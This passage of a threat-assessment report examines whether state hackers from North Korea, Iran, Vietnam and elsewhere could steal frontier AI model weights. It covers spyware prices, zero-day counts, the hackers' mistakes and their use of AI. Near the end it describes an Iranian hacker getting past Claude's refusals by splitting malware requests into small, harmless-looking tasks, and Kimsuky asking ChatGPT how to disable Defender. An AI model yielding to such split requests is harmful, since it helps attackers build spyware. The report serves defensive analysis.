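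Watching an intruder can help a company find every infected computer before it removes any, but it also gives the intruder more time to steal something or find an unmonitored route. BMW seems to have avoided serious harm. Kovacs's *BMW, Hyundai Targeted by Vietnamese Cyberspies* reports no evidence that the hackers reached its main data centre in Munich. But the claim that they took no sensitive data comes from an anonymous security expert, and BMW declined to discuss the case, according to Engadget's *Hackers targeted BMW, Hyundai in hunt for trade secrets* (2019). An AI developer could watch intruders as BMW did, with less risk, if the infected computers had no connection to the model servers.

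The hackers had turned to car makers in early 2019, just as Vietnam was starting to build its own cars. VinFast, a new Vietnamese car maker, opened its factory that June. The timing suggests an industrial motive, but VinFast was already licensing designs from BMW for its first two models, and none of these reports shows that the company asked for or received stolen data.

The evidence about the other car makers is thinner. Bayerischer Rundfunk said the same group had targeted Hyundai, apparently with another fake website, but there is no public account of what it took. Toyota's Australian branch reported an attack in February 2019 that disrupted its phones and email, but said no customer or employee data was exposed. CyberScoop reports that in March Toyota disclosed a breach at its Japanese sales offices that exposed information on up to 3.1 million customers. Toyota's Vietnamese branch said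 intruders might also have accessed its customer data. According to Sophos, at least one security analysis linked these attacks to APT32, but the link remains a suspicion. None of the three Toyota companies reported losing car designs.

### CyberOne, the suspected front company

In December 2020 Facebook removed APT32's accounts and linked the group to CyberOne, a Vietnamese IT company. *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam* (Gleicher and Dvilyanski, 2020) listed targets in information technology, farming, hospitals, the car industry and mobile services, as well as activists and foreign governments. The hackers posed as activists or businesses, and sometimes as people looking for romance. They created profiles on several websites so that these identities would pass a quick check. They also put Android apps with broad surveillance permissions in Google's app store.

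Facebook did not explain how it had linked the hackers to CyberOne. CyberOne told Reuters that it was not OceanLotus, according to The Hacker News (2020). It had advertised for malware analysts and penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Legitimate security companies hire for the same roles, so the adverts are weak evidence of a link to the hackers. If Facebook was right, Vietnam can recruit hackers through an ordinary employer, much as Iran uses contractors and front companies.

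### A turn towards targets at home

APT32 attracted much less attention after Facebook's announcement, but it kept hacking. ESET's *OceanLotus* (2026) reports that the hackers stayed inside a Vietnamese construction company from mid-2024 until early 2026. They also took over the update server of FireAnt Metakit, a program that many Vietnamese stock investors use. ESET saw only a few people receive malware this way, though the hackers could have sent it to many more.

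According to The Hacker News (2026), the FireAnt attack lasted about five months, from about 2 October 2025 to March 2026. The tampered 3CX app seems to have gone undetected for a much shorter time. APT32 may have lasted longer partly because it infected so few people.

ESET's *Vietnam-aligned OceanLotus pivots to spy on domestic targets* (2026) links the recent attacks to the Vietnamese government's anti-corruption campaign. ESET does not know whether the shift to domestic targets will last. The shift may reflect Vietnam's current intelligence priorities more than any loss of skill.

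APT32 may also have tried a method that could reach AI developers directly. Kaspersky's *OceanLotus suspected of using PyPI to deliver ZiChatBot malware* reports that in July 2025 someone began uploading malicious packages to PyPI, the main public store of Python code. The packages worked as described on their web pages but secretly installed malware on Windows and Linux computers. AI researchers write much of their software in Python and regularly download packages from PyPI. But Kaspersky only suspects APT32, partly because one component was 64 per cent similar to one the group had used before. Hackers often copy one another's code, so this is fairly weak evidence.

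Many researchers link a similar group, SideWinder, to India. Kaspersky reported in 2025 that SideWinder had attacked shipping companies and nuclear energy organisations in Asia and Africa. It often used a flaw in Microsoft Office that Microsoft had fixed in 2017, but when security products recognised its malware, it could produce a new version in under five hours. A group can therefore be persistent and quick to adapt without access to new exploits, though attacks on old flaws should fail against a company that keeps its software up to date.

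### Prices and customers

States can buy hacking tools and services in several forms. The table gives published prices and one state connected with each kind of purchase.

| For sale | Published price | State connected with a purchase | What it might give a thief of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone spyware | $1.15 million for ten iPhones (2016); €8 million for ten phones at a time (2022) | Vietnam | An engineer's messages, contacts and login codes |
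| A single iPhone exploit | About $1.3 million (2016); $5 million to $7 million (2024) | United Arab Emirates | The same, if the buyer can write the spyware that goes with it |
| Access to a company's network | Median $1,000, average $5,400 (2020–2021) | North Korea (suspected) | A first foothold, if a criminal has one to sell |
| The contents of an email inbox | $10,000 to $75,000 (charged in a 2025 indictment) | China | Correspondence and a way to impersonate its owner |

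The 2016 spyware price is what the Israeli company NSO Group reportedly charged for Pegasus, including a $500,000 installation fee. The €8 million figure comes from a leaked offer by its competitor Intellexa, which makes Predator. Both products can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone.

Vietnam appears to have used the Predator spyware in 2023. Amnesty International found that an account on X had posted Predator links in public replies to American politicians, the president of the European Parliament and others. Google's researchers connected the links to a government actor in Vietnam. Nobody has shown that any of these attempts infected a phone. Posting the links publicly seems careless, because it exposed them to investigators.

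The United Arab Emirates bought the iPhone exploit in the table from an American company in 2016. Former American intelligence staff then helped the country use it. The higher figure for 2024 is what the exploit broker Crowdfense advertised it would pay researchers. A government buying from a broker might pay more for sole use of an exploit, or less if several customers share it.

The network prices come from KELA, a security company that studied more than a thousand offers on criminal forums. Access to a frontier developer would presumably cost far more than the median, because few companies hold frontier weights. In 2019 SentinelOne found that the criminal group TrickBot's tools had delivered a backdoor linked to Lazarus. This suggests North Korean hackers had used TrickBot's access to infected computers, but SentinelOne found no evidence of payment.

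The inbox prices come from American charges against employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hack-for-hire company. Prosecutors said it sold stolen emails to China's security ministry and police. Files leaked from i-Soon in 2024 also list a price of about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. Since i-Soon's known customers were Chinese agencies, its prices are only a rough guide to what another state would pay elsewhere.

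### Google's count of commercial exploits

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Google could attribute 42 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Google linked 18 to commercial spyware vendors or their customers, 15 to state espionage groups and nine to criminals. This was the first year in which it attributed more zero-days to the vendors than to state espionage groups (Decipher, *Google*, 2026).

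The count of 18 zero-days overstates how much an AI thief could gain by buying from these vendors. Some attacks on phones needed three or more flaws, so the 18 may represent only a handful of products. The vendors also concentrated on phones and browsers, while state spies used just over half of their attributed zero-days against security appliances and other equipment at the edge of a company's network. A flaw in that equipment would be more useful for breaking into an AI developer than another way into a phone. Google could not attribute 48 of the 90 zero-days, so the true shares may differ.

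### Who can buy, and from whom

NSO needs permission from Israel's defence ministry to export Pegasus, which in practice rules out Iran and North Korea. In 2021 Israel reportedly cut the list of countries where its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37, leaving out friendlier states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Vietnam and the Gulf states can look for another seller more easily than North Korea or Iran can. The United States sanctioned Intellexa in 2024, but the company was still in business in December 2025. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025) republishes an article showing that Google was still warning people about Predator, Intellexa's spyware, that month. Sanctions can make it harder for a vendor to get paid or hire staff, but they don't necessarily cut off every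 customer.

Owners also lose control of their exploits. In 2025 a former executive of an American defence contractor pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight of its hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* describes a set of iPhone exploits that several spyware vendors and suspected state groups have used since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. A state that no reputable vendor will serve may therefore get the same tools later through a middleman.

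North Korea could afford to buy exploits. A $7 million iPhone exploit would cost about 0.35 per cent of the $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency that Chainalysis says North Korea stole in 2025. Criminal sellers commonly accept cryptocurrency and have little reason to ask who the buyer is. Finding a trustworthy seller would be harder than paying one, because a seller might offer a fake exploit, sell the same one to several buyers or report the purchase to the police. Iran could use middlemen too, though it has no comparable record of stealing cryptocurrency to pay them.

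### What a purchase would leave undone

Spyware on the right engineer's phone could reveal who manages the model servers and when they work. It could also collect one-time codes sent to the phone, and perhaps let the hackers approve a login there. But the weights are not on the phone, so the hackers would still need to reach the model servers and copy 1.56 terabytes or more out of the network. Developers can make this harder by blocking phones from those servers and requiring engineers to log in with a separate hardware key.

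In 2016, spyware for ten iPhones cost slightly more than the $1 million that RAND allows for an entire OC3 operation, but well under the $10 million for OC4. Even if an OC3 team bought such spyware, it would not become an OC4 team, because it would still have only about ten people to do the rest of the work.

North Korean and Iranian hackers already know how to get into an engineer's computer with a fake job offer, which costs very little. Buying phone spyware or a login stolen by criminals would give them another way in. Such purchases would matter more to a state that has money but few hackers of its own. That state would still have to find people who could move through a developer's cloud systems and copy the weights unnoticed.

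## How skilled these groups are: zero-days and operational mistakes

Few states can find zero-days regularly, and China is well ahead of North Korea in Google's counts. Hackers' mistakes are another measure of their skill. Since 2020, Iranian and North Korean hackers have left training videos, passwords and records of their victims accessible to outsiders. By then they had broken into a great many accounts and computers.

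### Zero-days by country

The table shows how many zero-days Google has attributed to Chinese and North Korean state hackers. The figures come from the review of 2025 by Charrier and colleagues.

| Year | All zero-days | China | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 12 | not given |
| 2024 | 78 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | at least 10 | 0 |

The review's text gives no separate totals for Russia or Iran. The Record reports that Google attributed 15 of the 2025 zero-days, firmly or tentatively, to state groups in China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries. At least ten were Chinese, so all other states, including Russia and Iran, had at most five between them. Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google's List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time* (2026) puts the state total at 12, probably because it leaves out the tentative cases.

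The fall in Google's count of North Korean zero-days, from five in 2024 to none in 2025, is weak evidence that the country's hackers have lost the skill. One attack can use several flaws, so the five may have come from only a few operations. Cyble's *FudModule Rootkit Targets Crypto, Linked to North Korean Citrine Sleet Group* (2024) counted three cases by early September 2024 of North Korean hackers using zero-days to install the same malware. In early 2026, Lazarus hackers used a new Windows zero-day in the Dream Job attacks on defence companies, and they may have been working on it during 2025.

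### Why the counts are too low

Google could attribute 42 of the zero-days used in 2025 but not another 48. If Chinese hackers used the same share of both groups, their total for the year would be at least 21. Nobody knows whether the shares are the same, and the most careful hackers are presumably the hardest to identify.

Other zero-days never enter the count because nobody notices them. Companies can't run ordinary security software on most of the routers, firewalls and VPN equipment at the edge of their networks, so an intruder there leaves less evidence. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such equipment and thought the true number was probably higher. They also suspect that investigators found fewer browser attacks partly because attackers have become better at hiding them. The 2025 total may still rise as investigators discover old attacks.

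A state that buys an exploit can also disappear from its own column, since Google counts spyware vendors and their customers together.

Because of these gaps, the table probably omits more Chinese zero-days than North Korean ones, so China's true lead may be larger than it appears. Chinese groups concentrate on the equipment that defenders find hardest to monitor, whereas the best-known North Korean exploits attack browsers and Windows computers, where security software is more likely to detect them.

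China also has more ways of finding flaws. John Hultquist of Google told Cybersecurity Dive that China's system for developing zero-days "includes industry, academia, and government". Google thinks Chinese groups increasingly share exploits with one another. In 2025 some of these groups stole internal documents and possibly source code from technology companies, which they could search for new flaws.

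### The Chrome and Windows attack of 2024

In August 2024 Microsoft caught North Korean hackers using a chain of exploits, in which each exploit opens the way for the next. Microsoft attributed the attack with medium confidence to a group it calls Citrine Sleet, according to Security Affairs. Mandiant calls the group UNC4736 and also blames it for the 3CX attack.

The chain began when the target visited a website that the hackers controlled. Microsoft could not confirm how they got targets there, though Citrine Sleet often uses social engineering. The site used a zero-day in Chromium, the software that Google's Chrome browser is built on, to run code on the target's computer. Chromium runs web pages in a "sandbox", a restricted area that keeps their code away from the rest of the machine, so the hackers could still do very little.

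They then escaped the sandbox by exploiting a flaw in the kernel, the core of Windows. Finally, they loaded FudModule, a rootkit (malware that hides by changing the operating system itself). It let them read and alter the kernel's memory, which can allow malware to hide from security programs.

Only the first exploit was certainly a zero-day when Citrine Sleet used it. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw on 13 August, before it discovered the attack, and The Hacker News (2024) reports that the hackers used the flaw after the fix came out. They may have found it themselves, got it from someone else or worked it out from Microsoft's fix. Divya, a journalist at GBHackers, notes that the Windows update blocks the whole chain. A company that installed updates within days would probably have stopped the attack, even though it began with a zero-day.

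An exploit chain like this would help the hackers against an engineer who refuses to run strangers' code, because the engineer only has to open a web page. But it gives them control of one computer, just as a fake coding test would. This chain also worked only on Windows, and some of the engineers whose computers led to the Bybit and Binance thefts used Macs.

The rootkit suggests that North Korean groups share their better tools. Microsoft had also seen Diamond Sleet, a North Korean spying group, use it, and had found the two groups using some of the same servers. A group that Pyongyang had told to steal model weights might therefore be able to use a zero-day that another group had found.

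### Flaws that already have a fix

Iranian hackers seem to rely more on flaws that are already public. In August 2024 American agencies described an Iranian group that broke into organisations through known flaws in firewalls and VPN equipment. SecuriTricks' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025) says that Charming Kitten attacked email servers with ProxyShell, a set of exploits for flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2021. The group has a team that develops exploits, but such a team can build working tools from published flaws without finding new ones.

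Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean hackers target 30 South Korean servers and domains in cyberoperation* describes a campaign that the security company Cyfirma attributes to the North Korean group Lazarus. The hackers used two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and had a list of 216 vulnerable servers in ten countries. They used stolen administr

ators' passwords to extend the operation to 581 machines. Cyfirma obtained chat records in which the hackers discussed whom to attack and how.

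Talos, the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, found that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian hackers all tend to get in through software flaws and stolen identities. They differ more in speed than in method. Chinese groups exploited new flaws almost as soon as they became public, so a company that takes a week to install a fix could still be exposed to a fast group even if it is safe from slower ones.

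### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023 a Chinese group called Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge access tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Peach Sandstorm similarly tried to forge logins by attacking companies' own login servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of American officials and private experts, reports that Storm-0558 took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

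Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it open company and government accounts too. Microsoft did not know about the flaw and guesses that the hackers found it by trial and error.

How they got the key is still unclear. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months later it had not confirmed any of them.

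The best lead is an earlier intrusion. Microsoft believes the hackers infected the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a login to its own network. In 2021 the hackers copied an access token from the infected computer and used it to log in as the engineer. They searched internal documents for information about Microsoft's cloud and login systems.

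TraderTraitor used a very similar trick when it stole a developer's tokens at Safe, but the Chinese hackers knew more about login systems. Google connects them to the hackers who broke into Google and other companies in 2009. Those hackers looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it and the places where companies kept their keys. By 2023 the group may have been studying login systems for 14 years. No public case shows North Korean or Iranian hackers stealing a key with anything like this reach.

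The intrusion nevertheless succeeded partly because of Microsoft's mistakes, and the board called it preventable. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, and Microsoft had stopped replacing this type of key in 2021, after a manual replacement led to a large outage. The State Department discovered the theft with an alert it had built using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence.

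A signing key is a few kilobytes at most, so limits on outgoing data would not prevent its theft. Those limits would still hinder a thief who used a cloud provider's key to read model weights, because the thief would have to copy the weights out.

### Patience and simple methods in Russian operations

Russia's attack on SolarWinds took patience and a lot of staff. In autumn 2019 the hackers put harmless test code into the company's software, months before they added a backdoor, and they later had the networks of about a hundred victims to explore. Someone stealing model weights would need fewer analysts, because they would have only one victim.

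The Cyber Safety Review Board also mentions a second intrusion at Microsoft, in which another state's hackers reached highly sensitive emails and source code. Microsoft disclosed it in January 2024 and blamed Russian intelligence. The hackers started by password spraying an old test account, a method Iran's Peach Sandstorm also uses. Strong groups save their zero-days when something simpler will work, so counting zero-days leaves out much of what makes these groups dangerous. It would also leave out the thefts from Bybit and Binance, in which no investigator has reported a zero-day.

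### Charming Kitten's videos and paperwork

In May 2020 IBM found more than 40 gigabytes of files on a badly configured server used by a group that overlaps with Charming Kitten. In *New research exposes Iranian threat group operations*, Wikoff and Emerson describe screen recordings that the hackers had made. Some were training videos on how to copy contacts, photos and stored files from an email account.

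Others showed a hacker going through the accounts of an American sailor and a Greek naval officer. The hacker deleted emails that warned of suspicious logins and tried the two victims' passwords on at least 75 websites, including a pizza delivery service. When a site required a second login step, the hacker gave up and tried another account. By 2025, however, the group's fake login pages could also collect the codes for that second step.

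The embarrassment did not make the hackers much more careful. A year later, the paper *Itg18* reported that the hackers were still leaving stolen files on open servers. IBM had found almost two terabytes of compressed data there since 2018. That is larger than Kimi K3's weights, but it came from many victims over several years. The hackers did so much by hand that IBM thought the group must employ many people.

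A larger exposure followed in October 2025, when someone published Charming Kitten's internal documents on GitHub. DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025) describes the group, also known as APT35, as a military bureaucracy that works to quotas. Hackers filed monthly reports on their hours, completed tasks and phishing success rates, and supervisors signed them.

CloudSEK, a security company, has high confidence that the documents are authentic. It matched payments recorded in them to Bitcoin's public ledger, and source code in them to malware that another company had analysed. Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed* says it is unclear who published the files. It also says the files show the group breaking into devices and extracting data, whereas outsiders had thought it did little except phishing.

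The person who published the documents may have been a disgruntled employee or a foreign spy, so the leak is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* reports better evidence of carelessness, which is that the group left servers running and passwords usable for weeks after the documents became public.

### A North Korean hacker who may be Chinese

In August 2025 two people calling themselves Saber and cyb0rg published files from the computer and server of a hacker they believed belonged to Kimsuky. *APT Down* (Saber and cyb0rg, 2025) lists source code from the South Korean foreign ministry's email system, thousands of government employees' digital certificates, tools for querying an internal government network, and passwords for a South Korean mobile operator.

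The hacker had some good tools, including a backdoor that hid inside the Linux kernel, but protected them poorly. Anyone who knew a fixed value in the code could open the control page of his phishing site without its password. He also left his email address in the public record of one of his domains.

His nationality matters because a Chinese hacker's mistakes would reveal little about North Korean skill. His computer used Korean settings, and some of his domains and code matched earlier Kimsuky attacks. But he translated Korean into Chinese, took a Chinese public holiday off and looked at Taiwanese government and military websites. Saber and cyb0rg cautiously concluded that he was Chinese and served the aims of both China and North Korea. The South Korean security company AhnLab went further in *Larva-25010*, saying that he spoke no Korean and collaborated with Kimsuky.

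He worked roughly nine to five Pyongyang time, but Beijing is only an hour behind, so his hours don't settle the matter. One of his tools exploited a flaw in Ivanti's VPN products that a Chinese group had used as a zero-day. The flaw had been public for months by June 2025, when Saber and cyb0rg copied the files, so the tool is only modest evidence of a Chinese connection. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* treats the operation as part North Korean and part Chinese.

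There are doubts about the leakers too. Saber told The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025) that they had found the hacker "by accident". War on the Rocks' *The Leak That Targeted the Leakers* (2025) notes that the leakers never explained how they got in, and suspects that an intelligence service was involved. It advises accepting the files as genuine but treating the story around them as contested.

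### The fake recruiters' own security

North Korea's fake recruiters have exposed themselves repeatedly. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, April 2026) describes a group that Hutchins's employer, the security company Expel, calls HexagonalRodent. Hutchins had high confidence that the group worked for North Korea and suspected that its members had started out as fraudulent IT workers.

Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* reports that Expel obtained data on 2,726 infected computers belonging to developers, from which the hackers had copied 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets. The hackers used commercial AI tools to write malware and build websites for invented companies. Some targets had asked AI models to inspect the hackers' coding tests and easily found the backdoors, so the hackers began using AI models to check the tests themselves.

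The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users* reports that HexagonalRodent stole up to $12 million in the first three months of 2026. That is at most about $4,400 per infected computer. The group did not try to move from a programmer's computer into the employer's network, the step that made the Binance theft possible.

In August 2026 the security company Kumio said it had copied 5 terabytes of data from North Korean hackers' servers. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *미국 보안업체에 뚫린 북한 해킹조직…1천640개 기업 공격 사실 확인* (2026) reports that the data showed attacks on 1,640 companies in 57 countries over two years. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Północnokoreańscy hakerzy budują zaplecze AI. Wykorzystują lokalne modele językowe*, the hackers infected computers with fake coding tests. A company may be counted as attacked only because one of its programmers ran such a test, so one cannot tell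 from the total how many networks the hackers explored.

RedUSERS's *Investigador revela el alcance de los ataques informáticos de Corea del norte* (2026) says that Kumio's researcher, Vangelis Stykas, spent months inside the servers and warned several of the companies. Some of the hackers had infected themselves with their own malware. They also apparently failed to notice someone copying data from their systems that totaled more than three times the size of Kimi K3's weights.

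The following month, Japan and three other governments said North Korean hackers had used fake job offers to infect over 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries since December 2025, a still larger figure (Інше ТВ, *Хакери КНДР атакували ІТ-інженерів у 100 країнах і викрали криптовалюту*, 2026). The hackers stole at least $10.9 million, or about $360 per device. Some of these victims may also appear in Expel's and Kumio's figures.

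### Why careless hackers are easier to study

Operational mistakes can help defenders find hackers' servers. *Inside DPRK Operations* describes North Korean groups that repeatedly reuse security certificates and leave folders of tools open on their servers. Anyone who finds one server can use these habits to find others, and a developer can then block those servers or search its network for connections to them.

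The hackers reached their victims despite these mistakes. Charming Kitten was still stealing accounts five years after IBM found its videos, and the fake recruiters had infected thousands of computers before outsiders published their records. By the time a company learns from such a leak that it was hacked, the hackers may already have taken what they wanted.

Exposed teams also make a country's hackers look more careless than they are, because careless teams are more likely to be exposed. Suppose one team in five is careless, and that in any year a careless team has a 50 per cent chance of exposing itself and a careful team has a 5 per cent chance. About 71 per cent of the exposed teams would then be careless, compared with 20 per cent of all teams. The real proportions are unknown, but the effect must exist to some degree.

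It is often hard to tell which kind of team an exposed operator belongs to. Hudson Rock's *Exclusive Look Inside a Compromised North Korean APT Machine* says that common password-stealing malware had infected a "high-level" hacker it links to the Bybit theft. Flashpoint's *Beyond the Malware* (2025) discusses the same infection but connects the person to North Korea's IT workers. If he was an ordinary IT worker, his mistake is weak evidence of how carefully TraderTraitor's best people work. The same applies to the North Korean payment system described in CryptoPotato's *ZachXBT Uncovers $3.5M Operation by North Korean Fake Devs Inside Crypto Firms*, where several users had kept the default password.

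Stronger states have leaks too. Files from the Chinese contractor i-Soon became public in 2024, and DomainTools' *It's 6'n the Mornin' (and my Newsletter at your door!)* describes an alleged leak from another, KnownSec, in November 2025.

An AI developer should therefore expect a more careful opponent than the average hacking team that has been exposed, since a government that badly wanted model weights would presumably send its best people. Those hackers might not have to break in themselves. In *INSIDE THE MACHINE*, the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 relays a warning from Hutchins that the cryptocurrency thieves keep their access to companies they have no use for, and that a North Korean spying team could take over that access at any time.

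## Help from Russia, China and AI models

North Korea and Iran might get help in reaching a frontier developer's model weights. Russia or China could give them exploits, intelligence or training, and AI models could do work that their hackers do slowly or badly. There is good evidence that North Korean and Iranian hackers use AI, mostly to work faster. There is much less evidence that Russia or China has helped them break into companies.

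### What the treaties promise

Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a partnership treaty in Pyongyang in June 2024. In its best-known article, each country commits to giving the other military help in a war. In other articles, they promise to cooperate on AI, information technology and "international information security", a phrase Russia uses for controlling online content as well as protecting networks. The treaty does not mention sharing hacking tools, but governments would be unlikely to publish such a promise.

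Russia and Iran signed an information security agreement in January 2021 and a broader partnership treaty, without a mutual defence clause, in January 2025. The 2025 treaty commits the two countries' intelligence and security services to exchanging information and experience, which could include hacking methods.

Most of the help Iran is known to have received is of other kinds. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) connects Iran's progress in AI with Russian drone technology and Russian and Chinese surveillance systems. But the AI models it names in its account of Iranian hacking are ChatGPT and Gemini, both American.

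### Cables, servers and people abroad

North Korea connects to the internet through China Unicom, a Chinese company, and since 2017 through TransTeleCom, a Russian one. In April 2025 the security company Trend Micro traced attacks by North Korean hackers posing as recruiters to Russian internet addresses registered in Khabarovsk and in Khasan, a town on the North Korean border. Many of North Korea's fraudulent IT workers live in China or Russia, and Chinese banks and brokers have handled their earnings.

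China and Russia could probably stop much of this activity, so they evidently tolerate it. Their tolerance would help hackers steal model weights, though it would not give them any skill they lack. North Korea, for example, has very few internet connections of its own, but its hackers could send the weights to a server in China or Russia and carry them home on a hard disk.

### Possible signs of joint operations

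In November 2025 the security company Gen Digital reported a possible link between Russian and North Korean hackers. That July it had seen Gamaredon, a Russian intelligence group that spies on Ukraine, using a server. Four days later it found malware on the same server that it attributed to the North Korean group Lazarus. Gen thought the groups might be sharing resources, but it acknowledged that the server could have been a proxy, which relays traffic for other machines. Two groups can use the same proxy without knowing about each other.

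Hackers also steal from one another. In 2019 British and American agencies said that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge. Other tools spread among many groups. Anthropic found a Russian group using DarkSword, a set of iPhone exploits that several spyware vendors and suspected state groups already had. Finding the same tool in two countries' operations is therefore weak evidence that one country gave it to the other.

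The hacker whose files Saber and cyb0rg published in 2025 is the best-known possible case of Chinese help to North Korea. He appeared to serve both countries, but DomainTools calls Chinese logistical support for his work only "possible". Russian volunteers have helped Iran more openly. According to daily.dev, the Russian group NoName057 joined pro-Iranian attacks after the war began in February 2026. The group is known for flooding websites with traffic, which would not help copy model weights.

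| Kind of help | Public evidence | Use to a thief of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internet links and a base abroad | Well documented for North Korea, in both Russia and China | Faster connections and somewhere to receive the weights |
| Shared servers | One suspected Russian and North Korean case | Little, since anyone can rent a server |
| Shared targets | Russian volunteers joined pro-Iranian attacks | Little, except as a distraction |
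| Exploits or joint break-ins | No confirmed case | Possibly large |
| Intelligence about a company and its staff | No confirmed case | Possibly large |

### Why a patron might hold back

North Korea spies on both of its patrons, Russia and China. Its hackers spent at least five months inside the network of the Russian missile maker NPO Mashinostroyeniya, and the American indictment of Rim Jong Hyok lists an energy company in Shenzhen among the victims. If Russia gave North Korea a good exploit, North Korea's hackers could use it against Russian arms companies.

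An exploit is also more likely to be discovered if more people use it. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, the patron can no longer use the exploit against targets that install the update. North Korean hackers have repeatedly left tools and passwords on open servers, so sharing an exploit with them would be risky. If investigators traced the exploit back to Russia or China, the patron would also share the blame for the theft. A patron that wanted the weights could steal them itself and decide later whether to share them.

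Russia has reason to help North Korea, which has sent it troops and artillery shells for the war in Ukraine. It could return some of that help at little loss to itself by sharing an older exploit, a list of a company's engineers or a few intercepted messages. RAND lists intercepted communications among the resources of an OC4 attacker, and North Korea probably has little access of its own to American networks. Passing on such information would leave hardly any trace for a security company to find. The lack of public evidence is therefore stronger evidence against shared malware than against shared intelligence.

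### Kimsuky's local models

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians described what it had found on servers that Kimsuky used to control its malware. The hackers had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that run AI models on a user's own computer. They had also set up a feature that lets a model search a collection of documents before it answers. Other files included components for building AI agents, speech-to-text software, and Korean-language tutorials.

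Genians concluded that the hackers were still learning to add existing models to their tools. It found no sign that they were training models themselves, and they broke in with malicious files sent by email, as they had for years. Some of their use of AI was very basic. One hacker typed a question in Korean about switching off a Microsoft Defender feature, translated it into English and pasted it into ChatGPT. In another request, typed with North Korean spellings, a hacker asked for data to be checked for cryptocurrency and Gmail passwords, and for this not to be done "haphazardly".

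Genians sells security software and recommends it in the same report. No one had independently confirmed its findings when Reuters covered them, according to KSL's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*. But the spelling and the installed files are fairly specific evidence, and none of the activity required much skill.

A model that runs locally sends nothing to an AI company, so no company can notice the misuse and close the account. If hackers copied an AI developer's internal documents, a model could also save them a lot of reading by searching for the names of the people who run the model servers and for descriptions of where the weights are stored.

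The programs Genians found are mostly used with models small enough for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. North Korean hackers could rent such chips, or use a larger model through someone else's service, but they would depend on a company that might notice them.

### Iranian accounts on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several Iranian operations, including four that involved surveillance, military reconnaissance or malware. Most of the work in those four was surveillance, much of it of Iranians. In the first case, Anthropic closed 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities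 of social media users.

A second group used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora and to disguise malware. In a third case, someone compiled information on American warships, including published flaws in their satellite and communications equipment.

The fourth case comes closest to what a thief of model weights would need. An Iranian hacker used free accounts to build malware that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. He also developed tools to steal login tokens from an infected computer and use them to download the owner's Microsoft 365 mailbox. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did so less consistently when he split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic saw him build and test these tools but did not see him use them in an attack.

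Other companies have also reported Iranian hackers using AI. According to Recorded Future, Google saw APT42 give Gemini a target's biography and ask for a believable persona or situation to start a conversation. Check Point thought Nimbus Manticore, the group that sends fake job offers to software engineers, had used AI to write a backdoor. Recorded Future concludes that AI has very likely sped up what Iran could already do rather than given it new capabilities.

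A campaign against Iranian activists in January 2026 shows the limits of help from AI models. The security company HarfangLab, cited by Recorded Future, found that the hackers had used AI to build the malware quickly, but had done so hastily and without understanding it well.

### When AI supplies missing knowledge

For industrial sabotage, it is harder to tell whether AI gives hackers new abilities or only speeds up their work. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes suspected Iranian hackers who connected to exposed controllers with the manufacturer's own software and changed the readings that operators saw. They didn't need an exploit, but causing serious damage requires knowledge of the machinery. Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to repeat six months of research on one maker's refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for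 about $6.

In practice, AI gives a new ability to a hacker who could never have spent six months studying refrigeration, even if it would only save an expert time. Recorded Future found signs that CyberAv3ngers had set up LiteLLM, a program that gives access to many AI models through one interface. It also saw traffic between the group's likely servers and servers hosting Claude. It has not established whether AI played a part in the attacks on European refrigeration.

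Iran's fake recruiters have not shown that they can get from an engineer's laptop to a company's servers, and they may lack the knowledge of cloud systems to do it. AI models can answer many questions about cloud systems, because most of the software is widely used and well documented. They would not have information on how a particular developer had arranged its servers, but they could help an intruder work it out.

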